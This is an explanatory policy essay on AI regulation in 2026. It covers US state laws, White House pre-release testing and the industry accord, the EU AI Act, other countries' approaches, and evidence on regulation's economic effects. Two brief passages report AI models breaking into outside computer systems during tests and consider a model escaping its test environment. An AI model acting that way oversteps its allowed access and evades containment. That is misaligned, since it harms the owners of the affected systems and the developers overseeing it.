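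The White House (2026) has published a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, a set of recommendations that Congress has not enacted. In June 2026, OpenAI proposed "reverse federalism", in which Congress would write recent and pending state laws into federal law, as Khan (2026) describes in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. How much this would help companies depends on whether the federal law would stop states from passing stricter rules. None of the main frontier AI bills before Congress in early December 2026 would override stronger state laws, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

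### The state laws that survive

| State law | What companies must do | Maximum fine | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, AI companions | Respond to signs of suicidal thoughts; remind users that they are talking to a machine | $15,000 a day | 5 November 2025 |
| California, Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
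| Texas, Responsible AI Governance Act | Not build AI meant to encourage self-harm or crime, or to discriminate unlawfully | $200,000 per violation | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 1 January 2027 |

California's law and New York's RAISE Act matter most for frontier models. Their strictest duties apply to developers that earn more than $500 million a year and have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, the same figure as in Biden's order. Each developer writes its own safety framework, describing how it tests for catastrophic risks and what it does about them, and the state can punish it for not following that framework. Neither state approves models before release.

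These rules are fairly light. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of yearly revenue for the smallest company that the California law fully covers, and a far smaller share for the leading developers. Publication probably has more effect than the fines, because it lets journalists, investors and rival companies compare what a developer promised with what it did.

States also postpone their own laws. In 2024, Colorado passed a broad law against discrimination by AI in decisions such as hiring and lending. It was due to take effect in February 2026, but the legislature moved the date to June 2026 after companies and the governor complained about the law.

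### Voluntary testing before release

In April 2026 Anthropic limited the release of its model Mythos Preview because it was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. This alarmed some federal officials, and the White House began drafting an order on testing models before release. The first version would have given the government up to 90 days with each model, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models*. Trump cancelled the signing in May because he worried about losing ground to China.

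The order he signed on 2 June cut the period to 30 days. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* reports that David Sacks, by then an outside adviser, secured the shorter period and kept the scheme voluntary when others wanted to make it compulsory. He and Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, also pushed for the clause that rules out any compulsory licence or permit. Trump ordered agencies to set up a clearinghouse for sharing information about software flaws, and gave them 60 days to design the testing process:

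1. Officials measure a model's hacking abilities with a classified set of tests.
2. The director of the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence agency, decides whether the model is a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before release.
4. A list of "trusted partners" gets early access too.

The administration finished a framework for this process in early August but did not publish it. On 4 August it went through the draft at the White House with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Outsiders know about the framework's contents from people who were briefed. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that it covers closed models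 that are state of the art and pose a risk to national security, though a person familiar with the briefing said neither condition was clearly defined. Under the framework, developers should submit models that are nearly ready for launch, and their own employees would have limited access to a model during its review.

Open-weight models seem to fall outside the framework, which spares their developers some work but also leaves out the Chinese models that worry US officials most. Some open-weight developers fear that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval.

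People with otherwise different views criticized the secrecy. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who supports tight chip controls, called it "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable federal rules, argued that a rulebook known only to tech companies cannot protect the public. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wanted a civilian agency in charge instead of the national security agencies.

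Officials have a good reason to keep the framework's hacking tests secret. If they published the tests, developers could train their models to pass them, and attackers would learn what the government looks for. But that doesn't explain why the definition of a covered model, or the list of trusted partners, has to be secret. A developer that hasn't been briefed can't easily tell whether its next model is covered.

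### When voluntary testing works like a licence

Officials had already used export controls against a company that released models they considered dangerous. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied the controls to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. People in other countries can normally use a public model over the internet, so the controls in effect forced Anthropic to withdraw both. The government let them return after Anthropic strengthened their security.

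Two weeks later OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, and said that the government had asked it to limit the launch. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this "bad news" for customers. OpenAI launched the model broadly on 9 July, a day after Axios reported that the administration had given its approval.

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these events make the scheme "voluntary" in name only. The think tank is close to the Democrats and has long criticised Trump, but Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute made nearly the same complaint, describing a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". The evidence for this view is fairly strong. OpenAI had just seen a competitor lose two products when it changed a launch plan at the government's request, and it waited for approval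 before going further. Still, the delay was only 13 days, and other developers may have cooperated because they wanted the government's help with security.

The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may need to restrict a dangerous model, but objects to a president doing so without published criteria, court review or congressional consent. In its hypothetical examples, a president favours a company in which his family has invested, or gives his own party early access to a model before an election.

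A formal licensing law would normally include public criteria, a deadline and a right of appeal. The 2026 arrangement has only the deadline, set by an order that does not require anyone to submit a model. It therefore has a disadvantage of strict regulation, because developers need to satisfy officials, and one of light regulation, because the public has no assurance about what officials checked.

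### The White House accord of 29 September 2026

Trump invited the industry's leaders to lunch at the White House after several developers admitted that their models had broken into outside computer systems during tests. Some of the leaders had also suggested slowing frontier development. Kumar (2026) reports in *Trump's AI summit* that the guests included the heads of Microsoft, AMD, Palantir and Broadcom and the founder of Amazon. None of those five signed the accord that came out of the lunch.

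Six companies did sign it, alongside Trump:

- Google (Sundar Pichai, chief executive)
- Anthropic (Dario Amodei, chief executive)
- Meta (Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive)
- OpenAI (Greg Brockman, president)
- xAI (Elon Musk)
- Nvidia (Jensen Huang, chief executive)

Trump posted the document on his social network, Truth Social. It has a page of text and a page of signatures, so some reports call it a one-page accord and others a two-page one. Trump published it as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (his term for AI), but the signed text is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) use Trump's name for it in *AISN #83*.

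The signatories begin with a statement of who is responsible for safety: "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Each company that trains and deploys frontier models should then set up "four layers of controls and audits". The fullest account of the text, webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), describes them as follows:

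1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and after release. It pays particular attention to cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and makes sure that its models do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
2. **An internal checking team.** A separate team confirms that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
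3. **An outside auditor or evaluator.** An independent organisation assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended.
4. **A board committee.** Independent directors receive reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and make sure that the company deals with what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards as models improve. They accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, but promised to take the steps in any case.

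Companies already check their financial accounts in much the same way, with internal controls, internal auditors, an outside auditor and a board committee. US law has required most of these checks at listed companies since 2002, after the accounting fraud at Enron. But investors can read the outside auditor's opinion, a public body inspects the auditors, and an executive who knowingly certifies false accounts can go to prison. The accord has no equivalent safeguards. According to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026), the accord mentions no consequences for companies that break it, and they can apparently choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private.

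The accord also has no equivalent of the Seoul promise to hold back a model whose risk is too high. If all four layers showed that a company's model was dangerous, the company would have to fix the problem but would not have to hold the model back.

### The case for and against the accord

Zuckerberg gave the fullest defence of the accord. In The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026), he explains that the companies wanted customers to trust that the technology works as intended, and calls the accord "a start" that the whole industry could agree on. Agreement was valuable in itself because the signatories differ widely on how dangerous AI is. A joint promise also removes one reason to delay, since a developer no longer has to pay for audits that its competitors skip. The companies could begin at once, whereas a law would have needed Congress, which has argued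 about AI for years.

Trump compared the accord to a constitution and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing", and Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei, who wants frontier development to slow down, also called the accord "a start". The signatories seem to disagree about what they signed. The accord could be useful if a law follows, because legislators could build on the companies' experience with audits, but if it replaces a law, the companies have little reason to make the audits demanding.

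Wheeler (2026) objects in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* that the accord lets developers decide the scope and scale of their own oversight. Suppose a company decides to add safeguards to any model that scores 90 or more on a hacking test, and its new model scores 85. An auditor can confirm that the company ran the test properly and followed its rule, but the accord doesn't require anyone to ask whether 90 was a sensible limit or whether the test measured the right thing.

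"Morally binding" promises may still have some legal effect. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive customers, which might include a company that advertised audits it never carried out. But the promises are so general that a court would find it hard to call them false even if a company did very little to keep them.

Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made similar promises in July 2023. In the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, they agreed to internal and external security testing before releasing their models, and to report publicly on what their systems could and could not do. The 2026 accord goes further on audits and boards but drops public reporting. Biden's officials had described the 2023 commitments as a step towards an executive order and legislation, and the order followed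 three months later. Trump, by contrast, told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

On the same day, Trump signed an order to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official use (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). The order cannot change the wording of laws, so he asked Congress to change it. He also proposed a ten-member board to oversee AI safety but did not name its members. On 4 October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). Putting an intelligence chief in charge followed the pattern of the June order, which has security officials decide which models deserve attention.

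### The EU's AI Act and its postponement

The European Union passed binding rules and then delayed some of them. Its AI Act, in force since August 2024, sorts uses of AI by risk. It bans a few, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour and reading employees' emotions at work. Providers of systems for high-risk uses, which include hiring, credit scoring, school admissions and policing, must manage risks, use suitable data, keep records, allow for human oversight and show that a system meets the requirements before selling it. Chatbots must make clear that they are not human. Most other AI software, such as spam filters, faces no new duties.

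A separate part of the act covers general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. Their developers must write technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, could pose a "systemic risk". The developer of such a model must also test it, reduce the risks, secure it against theft and report serious incidents.

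| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on unacceptable uses |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties |
| 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) | Duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit |
| 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) | Duties for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices and lifts |

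The European Commission proposed the two postponements in November 2025, for the practical reason that the technical standards were late. The act describes its requirements in general terms, such as an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and companies need detailed standards to know what an inspector would accept. Several member states had also failed to appoint the authorities responsible for inspections. The Commission was also under political pressure. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause, and the Trump administration had been attacking European technology rules since Vance's speech in Paris.

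To postpone the AI Act's high-risk duties, the Commission needed Parliament and the member states to amend the act before August 2026, when the duties would otherwise have taken effect. This makes postponement in the EU harder than repealing an executive order in Washington, and companies can rely on the new dates with more confidence.

A delay changes which systems the rules cover as well as when they start. A high-risk system that is already on the market when the duties begin is mostly exempt until its design changes significantly, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2030. If a company sells hiring software in 2027 and never alters it much, the duties may never apply to it, whereas under the original date they would have applied from the start. The 16-month delay therefore lets companies sell more software under the old rules, and employers will still be using some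 of it years later.

The EU did not postpone its duties for general-purpose models, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce them. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require the developer to reduce a risk. If that fails, it can restrict the model, withdraw it from the European market or order a recall. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €100 billion, the maximum would be €3 billion, thousands of times the maximum for a single violation in California.

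The European Commission's powers under the AI Act have limits. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The act also exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so it is uncertain how far the Commission can pursue a developer whose unreleased model escapes its test environment. Developers don't need the Commission's approval to release a model. In the summer of 2026, the US government had more direct influence than the EU over when new models came out, despite having no law on frontier models.

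### Japan, India, South Korea and the UK

Japan passed an AI law in May 2025 that contains no fines. Under the law, companies should try to cooperate with government policy, and officials can investigate harmful uses and give advice. Its main purpose is to promote AI, and it relies on Japanese companies' tendency to follow official guidance. That may work less well with foreign developers.

India decided against a general AI law. Its guidelines of November 2025 recommend applying existing laws, such as those on data protection and fraud, and filling gaps when they appear. The government has been much stricter about online content than about model development. In February 2026 it required platforms to label AI-generated material and to take down unlawful posts within three hours of an official order.

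South Korea's AI law resembles the EU's but has much smaller penalties. Since January 2026, the AI Basic Act has required companies to tell users when they are dealing with generative AI and to take extra care with "high-impact" uses such as health care and lending. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government said it would not impose fines for at least the first year.

The UK has no general AI law. Under a policy from 2023, existing regulators apply a common set of principles in their own fields, so the medicines regulator deals with diagnostic software and the financial regulator with automated lending. The Labour government said in July 2024 that it would legislate for the most powerful models, but then put off its bill. The AI Security Institute tests frontier models with the developers' agreement. It can publish a warning but cannot order a company to change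 a model.

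## Whether regulation slows AI development

People who want light regulation often argue that a new rule gives every developer more paperwork and delays its sales. Small firms cope with this less well than large ones, they say, so fewer people start companies and fewer new things get invented. Investors and engineers then move to countries with lighter rules. The R Street Institute points to Europe, where it says layers of digital law, now including the AI Act, have discouraged innovation and investment.

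There is little evidence about the effects of AI laws. The EU has postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk uses until at least December 2027, and it does not plan to evaluate the act until 2029, according to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025). The most careful studies concern other rules, mainly the GDPR, the EU privacy law that took effect in May 2018. The GDPR is a reasonable stand-in for the AI Act because both require documentation and risk assessments and allow fines that grow with turnover.

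### What compliance costs

CEPS, a Brussels think tank, carried out the cost study behind the European Commission's proposal for the AI Act. CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) estimates that a quality management system, the set of documented procedures that a provider of high-risk AI needs, costs €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and about €71,400 a year to maintain.

Most of this cost is the same whatever the firm's size. For example, two firms that each sell one high-risk product might each pay €250,000 to set up the system and €70,000 a year to run it.

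| | Small firm | Large firm |
|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | €2 million | €2 billion |
| First year's cost (€320,000) as a share of budget | 16% | 0.016% |
| Each later year's cost (€70,000) as a share of budget | 3.5% | 0.0035% |

The small firm's first-year bill would pay for four engineers at €80,000 each. Delay also hurts it more than the large firm, which has income from other products. If approval takes six months and the small firm has nothing else to sell, it spends €1 million while it waits.

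The GDPR affected small firms more, though its overall cost was modest. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) used seven years of records from a global cloud company to compare EU firms with similar American ones. Two years after the law took effect, the EU firms stored 26% less data and did 15% less computing than the American firms. The law's estimated effect was equivalent to a 22% rise in the cost of data, with smaller rises for larger firms. Total production costs rose by only 0.1% to 0.6%, because data is a small part of what most firms spend. AI developers depend more on data than most firms, so their costs probably rose by 0.6% or more. The paper's estimates leave out multinationals and any effect on innovation.

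The total cost of the AI Act has been in dispute since the Commission proposed it. Mueller (2021), in *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe*, put it at €31 billion over five years and predicted that AI investment would fall by almost 20%. CEPS objected that he had probably applied its estimate of a 17% overhead to all AI spending. CEPS had meant the 17% only for high-risk systems, which it assumed to be 10% of the total, and only for companies that had none of the required procedures already. Applying the 10% share cuts €31 billion to about €3 billion, before subtracting the cost of procedures that companies already follow.

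Mueller replied in ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) that the debate depends on how many systems regulators will count as high-risk. According to Tech Monitor, his side also argued that vague definitions and regulators' power to extend the list would increase the share of high-risk systems over time. So far the EU has instead moved towards delay and simplification.

Mueller was probably wrong about the whole economy but closer to the truth about start-ups. He said a small business could pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk product, which is CEPS's highest set-up cost plus a year of maintenance. CEPS called this too high because many companies already have a quality system, but a two-year-old start-up often doesn't.

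Later industry figures are higher. The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* cites a 2025 study by the German AI Association that puts the yearly cost at €300,000, including certification and staff. The German AI Association (2026) also quotes a legal technology company that faces about a thousand pages of relevant rules, more than a small firm can study. The association represents AI companies, so it has a reason to stress the burden. But it also asked the EU to keep the duty to make staff competent in using AI, which suggests it does not oppose every rule.

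Some alarming estimates of the burden of regulation depend on unusual assumptions. *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) cites research in which a 200% rise in compliance costs turns a start-up's operating margin from 13% to −7%. That 20-point drop implies that the start-up was already spending 10% of its revenue on compliance. This might describe a payments company, but few AI start-ups have a 13% operating margin.

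### Whether fewer companies start

The largest claimed effect of regulation on new products is in phone apps. Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared when the GDPR took effect, and the number of new ones fell by 47%. The number that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations within a year of launch fell nearly as much, so the missing apps would not all have failed.

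Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that the study by Janßen and colleagues has no control group, so anything else that changed in the Play Store around May 2018 would look like an effect of the GDPR. Janßen and colleagues admit that untreated apps are hard to find, because the law covers any app with European users wherever the developer is. Their survey of 650 German developers points to a smaller effect than the store data. One in seven had removed an app because of the GDPR and one in eleven had decided not to launch one. The survey probably understates the effect because it missed developers who had left the business, and the store data probably overstates it.

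Studies of investment are better designed because they compare Europe with the United States. Jia, Jin and Wagman's *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation* (2021) shows that European technology ventures closed fewer deals and raised less money than ventures elsewhere after the law took effect. The fall was largest for young firms and firms that work with data, as the theory predicts. Even DCI, a group that publicised and backed the research, said the long-run effect was unclear.

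### Whether less gets invented

A law can reduce the number of firms without reducing invention much if the firms it keeps from starting would have invented little. French labour law offers a good test because many duties begin when a company reaches 50 employees, including setting up a health and safety committee and a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll. In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (2023), Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen studied how French firms' patenting changed with their size.

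"The Impact of Regulation on Innovation" studies firms in France, where many labor rules apply only to firms with at least 50 employees. The share of firms that innovate drops sharply just below that threshold. When demand grew in a firm's export markets, firms generally patented more, but those just under the threshold responded much less, apparently because they did not want to grow past it. In the paper's model of the whole economy, the rules act like a 2.6% tax on profits and cut total innovation by 5.7%, which would lower annual growth from 1.7% to 1.6%.

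The rules reduced incremental patents but had no negative effect on radical ones. A firm that is going to cross the threshold anyway wants an invention big enough to take it well past. If AI rules worked the same way, Europe would lose many small improvements and few breakthroughs. However, the rules studied concern employment and apply whatever a firm makes.

Tomić and Dragičević (2026), in *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation*, reach a more optimistic conclusion from patent applications to the European Patent Office. After the GDPR, EU applications for privacy technology grew by 23%, compared with 47% for American ones. But patents involving several countries, which they treat as a sign of quality, grew faster in the EU, by 71% compared with 44%. They suggest that the law discouraged trivial filings but not serious ones. The measure may favour the EU, because a project shared by France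 and Germany counts as international while one shared by California and Texas does not.

The patent evidence on AI is weaker than it looks. EU patents in core AI techniques grew by 98% and American ones by 79%, but the "after" period covers only 2021, when the Commission had just proposed the AI Act and no company had to comply with it yet. At most, the figures show that the prospect of regulation did not immediately deter inventors.

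The best AI-specific study of a single industry has the same problem. *Diagnosing the impact of the EU AI Act on market access* (Graham and Nur Akcan, 2026) examined AI medical devices over six years and found no sustained, statistically significant change in approvals, new patents or venture funding after the act was announced, although one dataset did show a difference between the EU and other countries. COCIR, a trade association for medical equipment makers, had forecast that compliance costs would rise by 30% to 40% and that European patients would wait three times as long as Americans for new devices. The study counts against the idea that firms would leave as soon as they heard about the act, but it can't test COCIR's forecast, because the duties for AI inside medical devices don't begin until August 2028.

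### Whether money and people leave

American investors pulled back from Europe after the GDPR. *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025) compared venture deals in the EU and the United States from 2014 to 2019. The monthly number of EU deals led by American investors fell by about 21% relative to deals in American ventures. Deals by EU investors fell by 13%, but that drop was not statistically significant.

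Some American investors stayed as junior partners. The probability of a deal shared between EU and American investors rose by about 37%, mostly with a European investor leading. An American investor who can't judge whether a European start-up complies with the law can rely on a local partner who can. This suggests that much of the damage came from uncertainty, which should fade as courts and regulators settle what a law means. The data ends 19 months after the GDPR took effect, which is too early to tell whether the uncertainty faded.

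Companies can also keep products out of a market without moving any work. In 2024 Meta said it would not offer its future multimodal models in the EU, meaning models that handle images and sound as well as text. Apple also held back AI features there. European users went without these products for a time, but most of the engineers were already in the United States.

Tomić and Dragičević found that American inventors contributed to more AI patents filed by European companies than European inventors did to those filed by American companies, by 22 to 47 patents a year between 2018 and 2022. They take this as evidence against a brain drain. But they classify inventors by where they live. A Polish researcher who moves to San Francisco then counts as American, so the method can't detect the kind of migration that worries European governments most.

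### How rules can help developers

Clear rules may bring in customers and investors who would otherwise hold back. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues this using evidence from other fields, including an analysis of 58 studies in which environmental rules drove innovation. Economists call the idea that such rules can drive innovation the Porter hypothesis. Tomić and Dragičević write that there is some support for the claim that regulation prompts invention, but that it remains contested whether firms are better off overall. Environmental rules also give engineers a target, such as a cleaner engine, while much of the AI Act requires records and procedures, which are harder to turn into a better product.

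The same paper cites a survey in which 57% of institutional investors named regulatory clarity as the main driver of growth. The survey was about digital assets, such as cryptocurrencies, so it is weak evidence about AI. Better evidence comes from Britain's financial regulator, which runs a "sandbox" where start-ups test products under supervision. Cornelli and colleagues found that firms raised about 15% more capital after entering it. The regulator chooses who gets in, which may explain part of the gain. The AI Act also provides for sandboxes, and the German AI Association wants firms that complete one to be presumed compliant.

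The app data offers little support for the idea that privacy protection attracts users. Apps collected less personal data after the GDPR, partly continuing an earlier trend, but Janßen and colleagues estimate that total app use would settle about 31% lower. That estimate is a model's forecast, based on a study with no control group.

One law can also replace many. The GDPR replaced a directive that each member state had implemented in its own way, and the AI Act gives companies one text for 27 countries. American companies make the same argument for overriding state laws. The benefit depends on consistent enforcement, though, and the German AI Association wants the EU's AI Office to settle cases where national authorities interpret the same provision differently. *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025) recommends clearer rules and fewer overlaps instead of deregulation, partly because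 firms that build high-risk systems on open-source models struggle to get the information they need to comply.

Rules can also spare small firms by applying only to the largest developers, as the strictest duties in California and New York do. Renting enough H100s to reach the two states' threshold of 10^26 operations would cost about $56 million at $2 an hour per chip. A $1 million compliance programme would add less than 2% to the cost of that one training run.

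A threshold can discourage growth, as it does in France. The German AI Association describes a "cliff effect" in the EU, where one funding round or rapid hiring can push a company out of the small-business category, and it then loses its simpler procedures. The EU is softening this by extending some of those procedures to slightly larger firms. Few start-ups are close to the American thresholds. The association also complains that big customers use contracts to pass their own duties down to small suppliers, so even a rule written for large companies can affect small ones.

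Frontier developers usually worry about delay rather than cost. A review before release postpones sales, but engineers can work on the next model in the meantime. If officials hold every model for 30 days, each one reaches the public 30 days late, but the gap between releases stays the same. A rule that stopped a company from training a model, or from using it internally for research, would slow development itself, but no law in force in Europe or the United States requires approval for either.

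### Why Europe's AI industry is smaller

Martens (2024) notes in *Catch-up with the US or prosper below the tech frontier* that the EU attracted only 6% of the more than $35 billion invested in AI start-ups worldwide in the first half of 2024. The AI Act can't have caused much of this weakness, since it became law only that summer. But companies may have expected strict rules since 2021, and the GDPR was already in force, so European regulation as a whole is a more plausible cause.

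Tomić and Dragičević used data on 33 countries from 2005 to 2023 to try to measure how much regulation contributes to the EU spending a smaller share of its income on research and development than the United States does.

| Factor | Share of the EU–US gap explained |
|---|---|
| Fragmented capital markets | 51% |
| Fewer high-tech industries | 48% |
| Less public research spending | 34% |
| Less venture capital | 12% |
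| Less integrated markets for products | 8% |
| Stricter regulation | 1.7% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because the factors overlap. The figure for regulation is statistically indistinguishable from zero. It is based on an index of general product-market rules, such as barriers to starting a business, which is a poor measure of privacy or AI law. The overlap also means that if the GDPR drove away American investors, as Jia and colleagues found, some of the damage appears in the table as a shortage of capital.

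Capital is still the best-supported explanation. Venture investment averaged 0.2% of GDP a year in the EU over the past decade and 0.7% in the United States, according to Jia and colleagues. Since 2013 the United States has had 137 venture funds larger than $1 billion, while the EU has had 11. Large funds matter more in AI than in most software, because a developer has to buy a lot of compute before it has customers. The sums have also grown, and AI companies recently received nearly half of the world's venture capital, according to the European Commission's *Funding the AI Economy* (2025).

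Europe's high electricity prices are a smaller handicap than they first appear. Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness put the region's industrial electricity prices at two to three times the American level. Suppose an AI chip costs $30,000, lasts five years and draws one kilowatt including its cooling. The chip costs $6,000 a year, and electricity adds about $700 a year at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour or $1,750 at 20 cents, so the higher price raises the total by about 16%. That difference could decide where a cloud company builds a data centre, but a start-up in Paris can rent chips in Norway or Texas. Waiting years for a grid connection does more harm to companies that want to build in Europe.

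A small home market holds back companies that sell AI products more than those that train models. An American start-up can sell hospital software in one language across a market of more than 300 million people. A Portuguese one faces new languages, insurers and health systems when it expands abroad. The AI Act removes only one obstacle to expanding within the EU, differing national rules on AI.

Where AI talent ends up depends partly on investment and compute. Martens writes that the EU does better at training AI researchers and producing AI patents than at attracting investment, but that the results tend to flow to the United States. Researchers who want large amounts of compute and high pay have good reason to move to where the capital is.

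Funcas' *EU Dependence on U.S. Technology* (2026) argues that the AI Act could reduce Europe's reliance on American providers if the EU also reforms its capital markets. There is more evidence that capital market reform would help than that the AI Act would. Deregulators might point out, correctly, that European capital markets are fragmented largely because 27 countries have different laws on insolvency, tax and securities, but those laws have little to do with the AI Act.

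## The case for and against precautionary rules

A rule that slows developers a little may still be worth having if it prevents a serious accident. But nobody knows how likely a serious AI accident is, or how often a given safeguard would stop one. The precautionary principle, an idea from environmental policy, is about what governments should do under such uncertainty. People use the name for two quite different demands.

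### Weak and strong precaution

Under weak precaution, a lack of proof of harm is no reason to do nothing. Governments adopted this version at the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, agreeing that a lack of "full scientific certainty" should not delay cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Under strong precaution, anyone who wants to do something risky must first prove that it is safe. A group of scientists and campaigners came close to this version in the 1998 Wingspread Statement, which puts the burden of proof on the proponent of an activity.

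Suppose a developer is about to release a model that is very good at finding flaws in software. Some experts fear that criminals will use it to shut down hospitals, but nobody has shown that they could.

| | Weak precaution | Strong precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to make the case | Officials need a credible reason for concern, but not proof | The developer has to show that the model is safe |
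| What happens before release | The developer tests the model's hacking ability, reports the results and adds safeguards that fit the danger | The developer submits its evidence, and a regulator approves or refuses |
| What happens if the tests settle nothing | The release goes ahead, perhaps to a small group of users first | The release waits |
| Familiar example | Closing a beach because a storm may come | Approving a new drug |

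The EU's AI Act is close to strong precaution for high-risk uses such as hiring software, and close to weak precaution for general-purpose models. Nobody could meet a strong precautionary rule if officials took it literally, because no test can prove that a model with hundreds of millions of users will never do serious harm. Drug regulators have the same problem, so they accept trials on a few thousand patients as good enough and sometimes withdraw a drug later. A strong rule for AI would also need a standard of "good enough", and most of the practical argument would be about where to set it.

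### Why act before there is proof

Companies can correct most of their mistakes, but they can't recall a model whose weights they have published, even if criminals later find a dangerous use for it. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that an irreversible step needs a larger expected benefit than a reversible one, even for a government that doesn't mind risk. Officials who delay a release can still allow it after they learn more, but they can't undo a release they have already allowed.

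Opponents of precaution answer that a closed model is easy to withdraw, as Anthropic showed in June 2026 when it took two models offline. That is a good reason to treat closed models less strictly than open ones, although the unpublished federal testing framework apparently does the reverse, since open-weight models seem to fall outside it. Withdrawing a closed model still doesn't undo what people have already done with it, such as stealing a hospital's records.

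Supporters also argue that developers take too much risk because most of the damage would fall on other people, who can't opt out. For example, a release with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of damage has an expected loss of $10 billion. A company worth $1 trillion can lose at most that much, so its own expected loss is at most $1 billion. If the release would earn it $5 billion, it has a financial reason to go ahead even though the expected damage is twice its gain. This example has become more realistic in the past few years. Basu reports that Anthropic, in its draft prospectus, set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

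Developers don't collect most of the benefit of a release. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators kept only about 2% of the value their innovations created, and customers got nearly all the rest. If that holds for AI, a release worth $5 billion to the company is worth about $250 billion to society. Even if the expected damage were $10 billion, the benefit would far exceed it, and a cautious developer might release too little. These figures are slightly misleading, though, because a precautionary rule usually delays a release rather than cancelling it. With a one-month delay, society loses a month of the benefit and gets a chance to avoid the damage.

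A cheaper alternative to precautionary rules might be to make developers pay for the harm they cause and otherwise leave them unregulated. Liability works well for ordinary accidents, where a court can trace the cause and the company can afford the damages, but badly for the largest ones, because a bankrupt company pays only part of what it owes.

The third reason for acting early is that clear evidence may arrive too late. In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, governments can easily change its course but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, people and businesses depend on it and change is expensive. In 1898 a British factory inspector, Lucy Deane, reported that asbestos dust was harming workers, but Britain didn't ban the last type of asbestos until 1999.

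Such examples are easy to pick with hindsight, because people forget the warnings that came to nothing. In February 2019, for example, OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2 for fear of misuse. It released the model that November, having found no strong evidence of misuse. The mistake, if it was one, did very little harm, because few people would have used GPT-2 in those nine months. Holding back a frontier model by mistake would do far more harm in 2026, when more people and businesses rely on such models.

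### What precaution costs

When a useful product is delayed, people go without its benefits, and sometimes they die as a result. In 2017, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, compared allowing self-driving cars on the road when they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. In most of their scenarios, the early start saved more lives, in some cases hundreds of thousands over 30 years, even though the cars would still kill many people. Nobody would notice the extra deaths from waiting, because they would look like ordinary road accidents.

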